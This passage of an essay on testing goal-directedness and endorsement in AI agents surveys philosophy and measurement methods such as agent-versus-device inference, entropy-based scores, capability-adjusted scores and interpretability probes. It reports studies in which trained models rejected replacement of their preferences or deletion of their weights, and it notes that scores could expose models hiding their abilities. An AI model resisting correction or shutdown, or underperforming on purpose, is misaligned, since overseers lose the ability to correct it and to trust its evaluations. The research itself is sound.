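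GPT-4o's run in Stroganov's experiment shows that a model can describe a new version of itself at length and go on behaving as before, so a tester must look at later behaviour. But the experiment isn't a test of endorsement, because it didn't first measure a preference and then offer the model a way to strengthen or weaken it. A prompt such as "be honest" may express a volition or just resemble the system prompts the model was trained on.

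Standing instructions can affect what an agent does. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values and let them improve programs for six tasks over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold changes and another favoured caution. Agents given the bold statement outscored agents given none in about 69% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while agents given the cautious statement tended to do worse than those given none. Irrelevant text of similar length made little difference.

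The researchers had chosen these values, so the agents didn't need to endorse them for the statements to work. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values, the differences in performance shrank. This might mean the agents moved away from their assigned values, but a program's score is only indirect evidence of that.

The closest case to Frankfurt's unwilling addict comes from one of Tagliabue and Dung's sessions. Opus 4 had been collecting coins from the room of criticism, then wrote that it needed to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins". It went back to the hallway and stayed there until the session ended, except for one visit to a room in which it read nothing. In another session, the same model kept entering and leaving the room of criticism for coins and described this as being "present for failure". The model disavowed the behaviour in one session and excused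 it in the other, which suggests that a tester needs many runs before attributing a settled attitude to it.

### Does the endorsement merely follow the preference?

A model might approve of whatever it is currently inclined to do. To test for this, the tester changes the preference and repeats the question and the choice of instruction. Suppose the booking agent stops early in 80% of its searches but chooses the instruction to open every fare in 70 of 100 runs. The tester then trains a copy to search thoroughly, and it stops early in only 15%. If the copy still chooses the instruction to open every fare about 70 times, its endorsement doesn't depend on its search habits. If the original had chosen the instruction to stop early and the copy chose the one to open every fare, the endorsement would probably depend on the preference.

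An endorsement that never changes could also be a stock phrase about thoroughness, so the tester should give the agent a reason to change its mind, such as good evidence that the cheapest fare on this site is always among the first ten. An agent that cares about low prices should then see little point in opening the rest. The most informative result would be an endorsement that changes when she alters the reasons for the habit but not when she alters the habit itself.

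Researchers already have several ways to alter a preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of the model Gemma-3-27B that predicted its choices between tasks. They shifted the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task the opposite way. Depending on which way they shifted a task's activity, the model chose that task about 1% or 99% of the time. Shifting the activity along a random direction had no effect.

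This method leaves the new preference out of the prompt, so the model can't endorse it just because it read about it there. But the same direction also distinguished true statements from false ones and could override refusals. Shifting it might change the model's evaluations generally, including its evaluation of its own preference. If the endorsement changed too, the tester wouldn't know whether the new preference had caused that change or whether she had altered both at once. Training a copy on a narrow set of choices would be slower but less likely to change the model's evaluations generally.

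Gilg and colleagues also found that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. When Gemma played an evil character, its preferences were very different from its usual ones. The tester should therefore keep the model in the same character throughout, or she may measure one character's preference and another's attitude to it.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, show how training can produce a model that defends its preferences whatever they are. Using short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, they trained one version of each of five models to identify with its preferences and another to identify with its weights. The dialogues contained no desires or value judgements. In hypothetical scenarios, the versions that identified with their preferences rejected a proposal to replace them 24 percentage points more often than the original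 models. The versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 points more often.

The first group of models was trained to believe that it didn't matter which preferences they had. If the training worked, those models would defend a new set just as firmly, and the control would show this. Resistance to change is therefore not the same as endorsement. The unwilling addict would welcome a change to his craving, while a model might resist a change to a preference only because it has learned to regard every such change as the end of itself.

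### Commitment without self-report

Fleig-Goldstein thinks we should look for commitments rather than higher-order dispositions. You might be disposed to become someone who scrolls through social media compulsively without thinking you ought to. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein holds that someone with a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself when she falls short and to try to do better. This suggests an addition to the test. If the booking agent chooses to open every fare but stops after ten, the tester can point this out and see whether it corrects itself.

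Fleig-Goldstein's own test, which requires no self-assessment, starts from the idea that the best available strategy depends on the goal, the environment and the system's limits, such as its memory or time. A system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it continues to do as well as its limits allow when those limits change. For example, a method of choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. A program with the meta-reflective capacity would change its method when it became able to look further ahead.

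The tester could limit the booking agent's clicks. With 40 clicks, the agent can open every fare. With five, it should open the most promising ones, such as flights at unpopular hours. When she lifts the limit, it should open all 40 again. An agent that still opened only five would have kept a strategy that was no longer the best. If the agent does equally well after a change, the tester also needs evidence that the change made the task harder, because otherwise the agent may not have had to adapt.

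Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment, which is a commitment to a goal or norm. He also argues that the conditions under which the capacity fails show how strong the commitment is. One vegan might eat meat when she is very hungry or when refusing would be rude, and another only when she is very hungry. The second is more committed, because she gives in under only some of the conditions in which the first does. If one gave in only to hunger and the other only to politeness, we couldn't rank them.

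The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to a more limited goal. Two vegans might eat meat to avoid starvation, one regretfully and against her principles, the other because her principles allow it. Training in self-control might lead the first to refuse, but it wouldn't change what the second does.

This is an attractive test of goal-directedness because it requires a system to find new routes to an outcome when conditions change, and the tester doesn't have to trust anything the system says. But it seems to give the wrong answer about what the unwilling addict endorses. He may be extremely resourceful at getting his drug when he has less money or time, so he would count as committed to taking it. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that he is also committed to abstaining, since he would abstain if we removed his craving. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why he seems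 to endorse only one of the two commitments.

### Can trained motives be a system's own?

Even a clear endorsement might not make a motive the system's own, because the training that produced the motive may also have produced the endorsement. Frankfurt would not regard this as a problem, because on his view the desire that moves a person is her own if she identifies with it, however she came to have it.

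In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control requires the agent to act from a mechanism that is her own, and that she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her choices affect the world, accept that she is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude for those choices, and base this view of herself on appropriate evidence. Children normally acquire this view as they grow up and see how others respond to what they do.

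The demand for evidence excludes someone whose view of herself was implanted by a manipulator. It also makes ownership hard to establish in a language model. Hao and Ho changed what their models said about themselves by training each version on 1,200 dialogues, and similar training could teach a model to say that it accepts responsibility. We couldn't tell from its statements whether it had reached this view by observing the effects of its own actions.

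The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a case in which the history of a person's values seems important. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so while Beth sleeps, he has brainwashers give her values just like Ann's. The next day Beth works as hard as Ann, and she fully endorses her new values when she reflects on them. Yet the values seem to be Ann's own in a way that they are not Beth's.

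Beth's case resembles that of a model with settled preferences whose developers give it new ones. It fits a model's original training less well, because there was no earlier agent whose values the training overrode. Another of Mele's cases is closer to original training. A goddess, Diana, creates a zygote and arranges every detail so that the person who develops from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action 30 years later. Ernie never loses any values of his own, but someone else designed him to act as he does.

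Derk Pereboom uses four similar cases to argue against compatibilism. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for moral responsibility proposed by Frankfurt and by Fischer and Ravizza. In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible.

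Some compatibilists reply that Plum is responsible even in the first case, as long as the manipulation leaves his capacities intact. Others look for a difference between the cases, for example by denying that a mechanism under someone else's constant control is Plum's own. A trained model seems to fall between the second and third cases, where intuitions are least reliable.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues against responsibility without relying on determinism. Someone must give a reinforcement learner a reward function before it can learn. If the function gives points for cheese and none for grapes, an agent that knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes can only choose cheese. The agent can't learn a better reward function, because it learns by improving its actions relative to the one it has. A second function that chooses between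 reward functions only moves the problem up a level, much as a third-order desire does in Frankfurt's hierarchy. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't responsible for doing bad things if its reward function is bad.

The argument applies less clearly to language models. Training a model on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward, as the agent with the top-row habit shows, so a model could knowingly choose something that would have earned it fewer points. But even if Sripada is right, the agent that always finds the cheese is clearly goal-directed. We can predict very well what it will do if someone moves the cheese, even though it may not be to blame for wanting it.

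The same is true in the manipulation cases. On the morning after the brainwashing, Beth would pass every test of goal-directedness that Ann would pass. She would find another library if hers closed, and drop a project if she learned that nobody would publish it. Plum would adapt his selfish plans in the same way in all four cases. So a system can pursue a goal whether or not the motives it got from training are its own, although whether they are its own matters for responsibility.

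A system's history is still useful evidence about which goal it has. If the booking agent's training pages nearly always listed the cheapest fare first, the tester knows to check whether the agent chooses by price or by position. But once she has seen what it does when the cheapest fare is not listed first, learning that a developer chose the training pages deliberately gives her no reason to change her verdict.

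Endorsement may also help predict whether a goal will last. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* warns that AI systems able to reflect on their goals might change them, a possibility researchers overlook if they assume those goals are fixed. If the booking agent disapproves of its short searches and can write to its own memory file, it may leave itself a note to open every fare. The tester's results would then be out of date, so she should repeat the test whenever the agent has changed its own instructions.

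## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The tester compared three hypotheses about 60 purchases by counting how many purchases each one predicted. This count gives a near-certain prediction the same credit as a lucky guess, and it doesn't show how well random guessing would have done. Alignment researchers have developed scores that address both problems. Calculating them requires a candidate goal and a way to observe the system's choices, but not a theory of reasons or evidence that the system recognises or endorses anything.

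### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and mostly chooses the actions that serve it best. If the two descriptions seem equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

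P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

For the booking agent, "it clicks on the top row" describes a device and "it seeks low prices" describes an agent. If every page lists two tickets, each description might give a probability of 0.9 to the ticket it predicts. While the cheaper ticket is always on top, A (for the agent description) and D (for the device description) stay equal, and the probability that the agent description is right is still 0.5 after a thousand purchases. If the cheaper ticket is then in the second row on three pages and the system buys it each time, A shrinks by a factor of 0.9³ = 0.729 and D by a factor of 0.1³ = 0.001, so the probability rises to 0.999.

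Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. In their agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device descriptions. A path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach.

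The result depends on which descriptions the tester includes. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that could switch goals predicted it far better. On another path, the triangle followed the walls, and the calculation classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues think a simple reactive rule explains this path without a goal of avoiding walls, though they admit that such a goal is a tempting explanation. They may be right, but the calculation didn't compare the two explanations, since the only goals it included were the balloons.

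When one kind of description fits badly, that can also look like evidence for the other. After 100 random moves, the triangle had a 92% probability of being a device, even though giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the moves better than either the agent or the device description. The formula makes the probabilities of agent and device add up to 1, so one can be high even when both descriptions predict badly. A tester should therefore also check how well the more probable description predicts.

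Orseau and colleagues suggest extending the method beyond grids by giving shorter descriptions more weight from the start. A thermostat is then a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, plays Go well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so it looks like an agent even though it only reacts to the board. That is sensible if the aim is to predict its moves, but the method can't distinguish a system that plans from one that has learned good responses to many situations. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also point out that the method was tested only on small grids.

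### How much better than chance a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions of behaviour with random guessing rather than with a list of devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal, and a model of how the system's decisions affect those outcomes.

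A goal alone doesn't say how competently a system pursues it. For every level of success that is possible, the method therefore takes the most random policy that achieves this level, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond the goal and its success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where π(d | s) is the probability of choosing option d in situation s, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that option, and the sum runs over all options d′. The number β says how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best option.

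The score is the average advantage of the best such policy over random guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where d is the option the system actually chose and n is the number of options. The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms.

Suppose the booking agent faces two tickets and buys the cheaper one 90% of the time. If the cheaper ticket is worth 1 and the other 0, β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 makes the policy predict the cheaper ticket with probability 0.9, and no other β does better. The score is

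0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37 nats

An agent that always bought the cheaper ticket would score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two options. The same calculation gives 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, matching the score in MacDermott and colleagues' example.

Ninety per cent accuracy thus earns only 53% of the maximum score. The maximum also grows with the number of options, reaching ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for a choice among eight tickets, and with the number of decisions, because their scores add up. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random, and a longer task can provide more evidence. Raw scores from different tasks therefore can't be compared.

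The score has some desirable properties. It doesn't change if every utility is doubled, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect and for a system that chooses at random. More surprisingly, an agent that always buys the most expensive ticket gets the maximum score for seeking low prices, because its record is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would distinguish this agent from one that buys the cheapest ticket.

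One test of the measure used a small grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. In a second test, the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four in each direction, and the agent followed the best policy for each version. Its score for the actual goal fell as the goal grew, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence of goal-directedness.

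A second version of the measure searches many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, so it doesn't need a known goal. In the same experiment, its score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

When a tester searches for a system's goal, the result depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. The top-row habit would then look like a strong desire to click on the top row. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the list of possible goals, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. But if the tester leaves out an outcome that the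 agent does care about, the score will be too low.

The measure also cannot show whether the booking agent wants low fares or only good marks from the automated reviewer. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, when a purchase affects the marks only through the price, the agent's score on the measure must be at least as high for the price as for the marks. An agent that cared only about its marks would therefore appear at least as interested in saving money as in getting good marks.

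The method also has practical limits. The tester must be able to try out various policies in the environment, so a log of past purchases isn't enough. The calculation may also become unmanageable in large environments.

### Separating effort from ability

A low score may mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore tested its agent's basic abilities before looking for a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build the correction into the score itself. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

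GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

where "actual" is the system's average performance, "random" is the performance of random actions, and "attainable" is the best performance possible with the system's own abilities. If random actions earn 2 points, the system could earn 10 and it actually earns 8, its score is

(8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75

A weak system can score 1 by doing as well as it can. A negative score means the system did worse than chance, so an agent that always bought the most expensive ticket would score below zero here. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the system could do.

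The difficult part is finding the attainable performance. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks in a simulated world of blocks and separately tested their ability to do each part of a task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of those towers as the attainable performance.

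The second task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, the model also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and a fifth of the replies contained a stray passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with noisy measurements. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks with three, four and five blocks, 30 times each.

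No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the first and fourth tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that chance could explain the shortfall. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro showed recognition without reaction when it wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

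The score separated effort from success. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers about as well there as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so their scores were lower. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just one kind of puzzle.

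Language models tend to perform worse in long conversations, which might have explained the results. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the first task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The second instruction resembles outcome devaluation, and the drop in performance is consistent with the model having had the tower as its goal.

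The score depends on the assumption that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. A model that put equally little effort into both would seem to have little ability and would score close to 1. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may skip measurements in pursuit of brevity, which would make it less directed towards building the tower but not less goal-directed overall.

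Thomas Kwa's post *GDM paper* objects that the test is already too easy, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. It can therefore hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa also notes that the test works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where success at the whole can be predicted from success at the parts. Both criticisms seem right. Kwa still thinks the score could help catch models that hide their abilities, because an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign.

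The eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same score for newer ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore demonstrate the method but are a poor guide to current systems.

### Unreachable goals, this cheese, and other mice

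*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern goals that a system can't reach or can't avoid reaching. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, every path is equally good, so a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. The same is true if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

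MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get here, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is correct, but it is consistent with interpreting the score as evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, and the experimenter should add cheese to get some. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' adjustment might help, because it accounts for what the system can do. It does help when the mouse is too weak to reach the cheese. But when nothing the mouse does makes any difference, attainable and random performance are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

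Some goals are easy to recognise even when the agent can't reach them. A booking agent may spend hours searching for a €10 flight to Lisbon and never find one. The tester can tell it that another site has such flights and see whether it goes there. This test depends on where the agent believes it could succeed, so it works even if no €10 flight exists.

Their second objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, food of any kind, or cheese today but not tomorrow. The same problem arose in the experiment with the enlarged goal. The researchers had given the agent a policy for reaching any of the goal squares, but the measure gave a higher score to the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest ones, because that is harder to do by accident.

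When several descriptions of a goal fit an agent's behaviour, the best response is to vary whatever distinguishes them. If the agent seeks cheese, the experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or block the nearest squares and see whether the agent heads for the others. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation that anyone cares about, the choice between them makes no practical difference. But there are always more descriptions than experiments, and a difference that seemed unimportant may matter later. A tester can establish that a booking agent wants a cheap ticket and not just a particular €89 one, but she can't rule out every finer description of what it wants.

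Rajcic and Søgaard's third objection concerns systems that influence one another. They imagine two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and choose their moves at the same time. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual way of calculating probabilities fails. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

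A tester can often remove the feedback between an agent and another party by fixing the other party's policy. If an airline's pricing program reacts to the booking agent, she can run the agent against a saved copy of that program and treat it as part of the environment. The result then holds only for that opponent, so she should repeat the test with several others. This works less well for systems that keep learning from each other, because fixing the opponent removes the interaction that may produce the behaviour she is worried about.

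Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe features such as persistence in realistic simulations of many agents than try to measure goals. Such simulations would be valuable for studying how agents interact. However, an observer can call an agent persistent only if she has some idea of what it is persisting at, so she still has to describe its goals. They are right that a score measures how well a system fits a model that someone chose. But whether the booking agent will buy the €89 ticket from the sixth row does not depend on the observer, and a good model should predict what the agent will do.

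### When a good fit predicts what would happen if reasons changed

All of these scores measure fit in the situations sampled, not what the system would do if its reasons changed. To see how much this can matter, consider again pages with two tickets, and score two agents for seeking the cheaper one. One agent always buys from the top row. The other compares prices and buys the cheaper ticket 90% of the time, wherever it is. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the following scores, in nats:

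| Pages with the cheaper ticket on top | Top-row habit | Price comparison with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |

On pages sorted by price, the habit scores higher than the agent that compares prices. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness, noting that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in a single early decision and then spend their time in different situations. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from goals that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

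In the last row of the table, the score and the test of reasons-responsiveness coincide. Let p₁ be the probability that the agent buys the lower ticket on the page when that ticket is cheaper, and p₀ the probability that it does so when the upper ticket is cheaper. The effect of the reason is again p₁ − p₀. If each ticket is cheaper on half of the pages, the agent buys the cheaper one in a proportion

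a = (1 + p₁ − p₀)/2

of all cases, and its score is

ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

The score then depends only on the effect of the reason. The earlier agent switched tickets in 82% of runs with a baggage charge and 6% without one, so the effect is 0.76, a is 0.88 and the score is about 0.33. The tester could report either the effect or the score, but only the effect shows whether the agent moved towards the cheaper ticket or away from it.

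In general, the two methods agree when the sampled situations include the changes in reasons that the tester cares about, and those changes are independent of everything else the agent might be reacting to. If the site puts a "Best price" label on the cheapest ticket, varying the ticket's row isn't enough, because an agent that follows labels would still score 0.69. Varying the label independently of price adds control variants to the sample. Even then, the scores don't measure receptivity, because they count only purchases.

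Even the right goal, with a perfect fit to observed behaviour, may not be enough to predict behaviour outside the sample. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. Two versions of the AI have different beliefs about how blood pressure interacts with the treatments, but both beliefs fit everything that happens to ordinary patients. Both versions expect a good outcome in 60% of these patients with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so both choose treatment 1. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, the first version expects a good outcome in 80% of them with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so it still chooses treatment 1. The second expects 40% and 80%, so it switches to treatment 0.

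The two versions have the same goal and pursue it perfectly, and no record of ordinary patients could distinguish them. Bellot and colleagues prove when such a record can rule out at least one choice in the new situation. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was common among the observed cases. Testing the AI on patients who take the drug would reveal its choice at once, but would leave the same uncertainty about the next drug. Similarly, a tester who wants to know how the booking agent handles a compulsory seat charge should test it on a booking with one, however well "it seeks low prices" has predicted its purchases so far.

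## Looking for goals inside the model

If someone could have read the beliefs of Bellot and colleagues' two medical AIs, they could have predicted, without giving a patient the new drug, which one would switch treatments.

Internal evidence might also show how the booking agent chooses tickets. An agent that adds up fares and charges will buy the same tickets as one that follows "Best price" labels, as long as the labels are right. A tester could tell them apart by moving a label to a more expensive ticket, but she would have to think of doing so, and the agent may detect that the page looks odd. If she could see whether the network uses the totals or the labels, she might not need to alter the page.

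### Present or used?

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every page the agent reads. A probe, like the ones that read the Othello board, learns to use the activations to predict some feature of the situation, such as which ticket costs least in total.

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* why a successful probe is not enough to show that a model represents a feature. On the theories of representation they discuss, an internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about that feature and the system uses the information. For example, a probe might read from a model's activations that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. To find out whether the model uses this information to continue the sentence, researchers can erase it and leave the rest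 intact. If the model then writes "is" instead of "are", it was using the erased information. Lasri and colleagues did an experiment of this kind and found that the erasure impaired the model's grammar.

A flexible probe may also compute the total itself by learning to add the fare and the charge. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the raw input and comparing the two.

To test whether the model uses a state, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can erase the state, add a pattern to it, or use activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If copying a state from the run on a page with a €40 baggage charge into the run on a page without one makes the agent switch tickets, something in that state influences which ticket it buys.

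### Recognising models by their training

Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, from 2024, used classifiers to look for goal-directedness in general, without specifying a goal. Their idea was that a policy is goal-directed if someone would be more likely to get it by choosing a reward function and optimising for it than by choosing actions at random. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier gives a probability of p that the policy came from optimisation, its goal-directedness is

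p/(1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 would score 4. Another version compares policies for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies for dense rewards, which most states provide. Sparse rewards should favour far-sighted policies, because an agent may have to travel a long way to reach a reward.

To apply this to language models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on one random token per text and others on every token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations. It also correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, and placed models scored on ten tokens between the two groups.

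Training evidently leaves traces that a classifier can detect, but it is doubtful that they amount to goal-directedness. A model scored on one token per text gets less feedback than one scored on every token, but it doesn't have to look further ahead. Xu and Rivera tested a related classifier that read policies directly. They took policies for a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

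### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for representations of a particular goal. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and the goal, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

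The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent doesn't seem to have relied on a habit such as heading right. In grids with a useless key, however, 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct each grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They used probes to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe made from a small neural network got about 70% of the squares right. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which can only weight the activations and add them up. The decoded maps were blurry, often with several squares near the goal marked as the goal, but the probe's best single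 guess was less than two squares off on average.

These maps can help explain the agent's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the agent represents it. Similarly, a driver with an outdated map may sensibly head for a road that no longer exists. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

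That may be true, but overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded maps did. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded maps. If the maps had captured what the agent believed, and it acted on those beliefs, they should have predicted its moves at least as well as the real grid did. The researchers suggest they lost information by reducing each blurry map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but more candidates also make a move more likely to count as optimal by chance.

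Another probe tried to decode up to ten upcoming moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often run straight for several squares. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, which suggests that the model's activations shift from encoding the grid's layout towards encoding the next move.

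To find out whether the model used any of this information, the researchers made pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move. They then copied activations from one run to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers changed it, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and doing so just before the answer is almost the same as copying the answer. The study provides good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B encodes a rough map and part of a plan, but it doesn't show that they produce its moves.

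### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a smaller network. The network learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, and its engineers did not give it a model of the puzzle or a search procedure.

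For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the puzzle. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

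They then changed the plans. In specially designed levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never step here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. In other levels, they did the same for the route along which the agent would push a box. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar strength:

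| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Learned by probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Learned by probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
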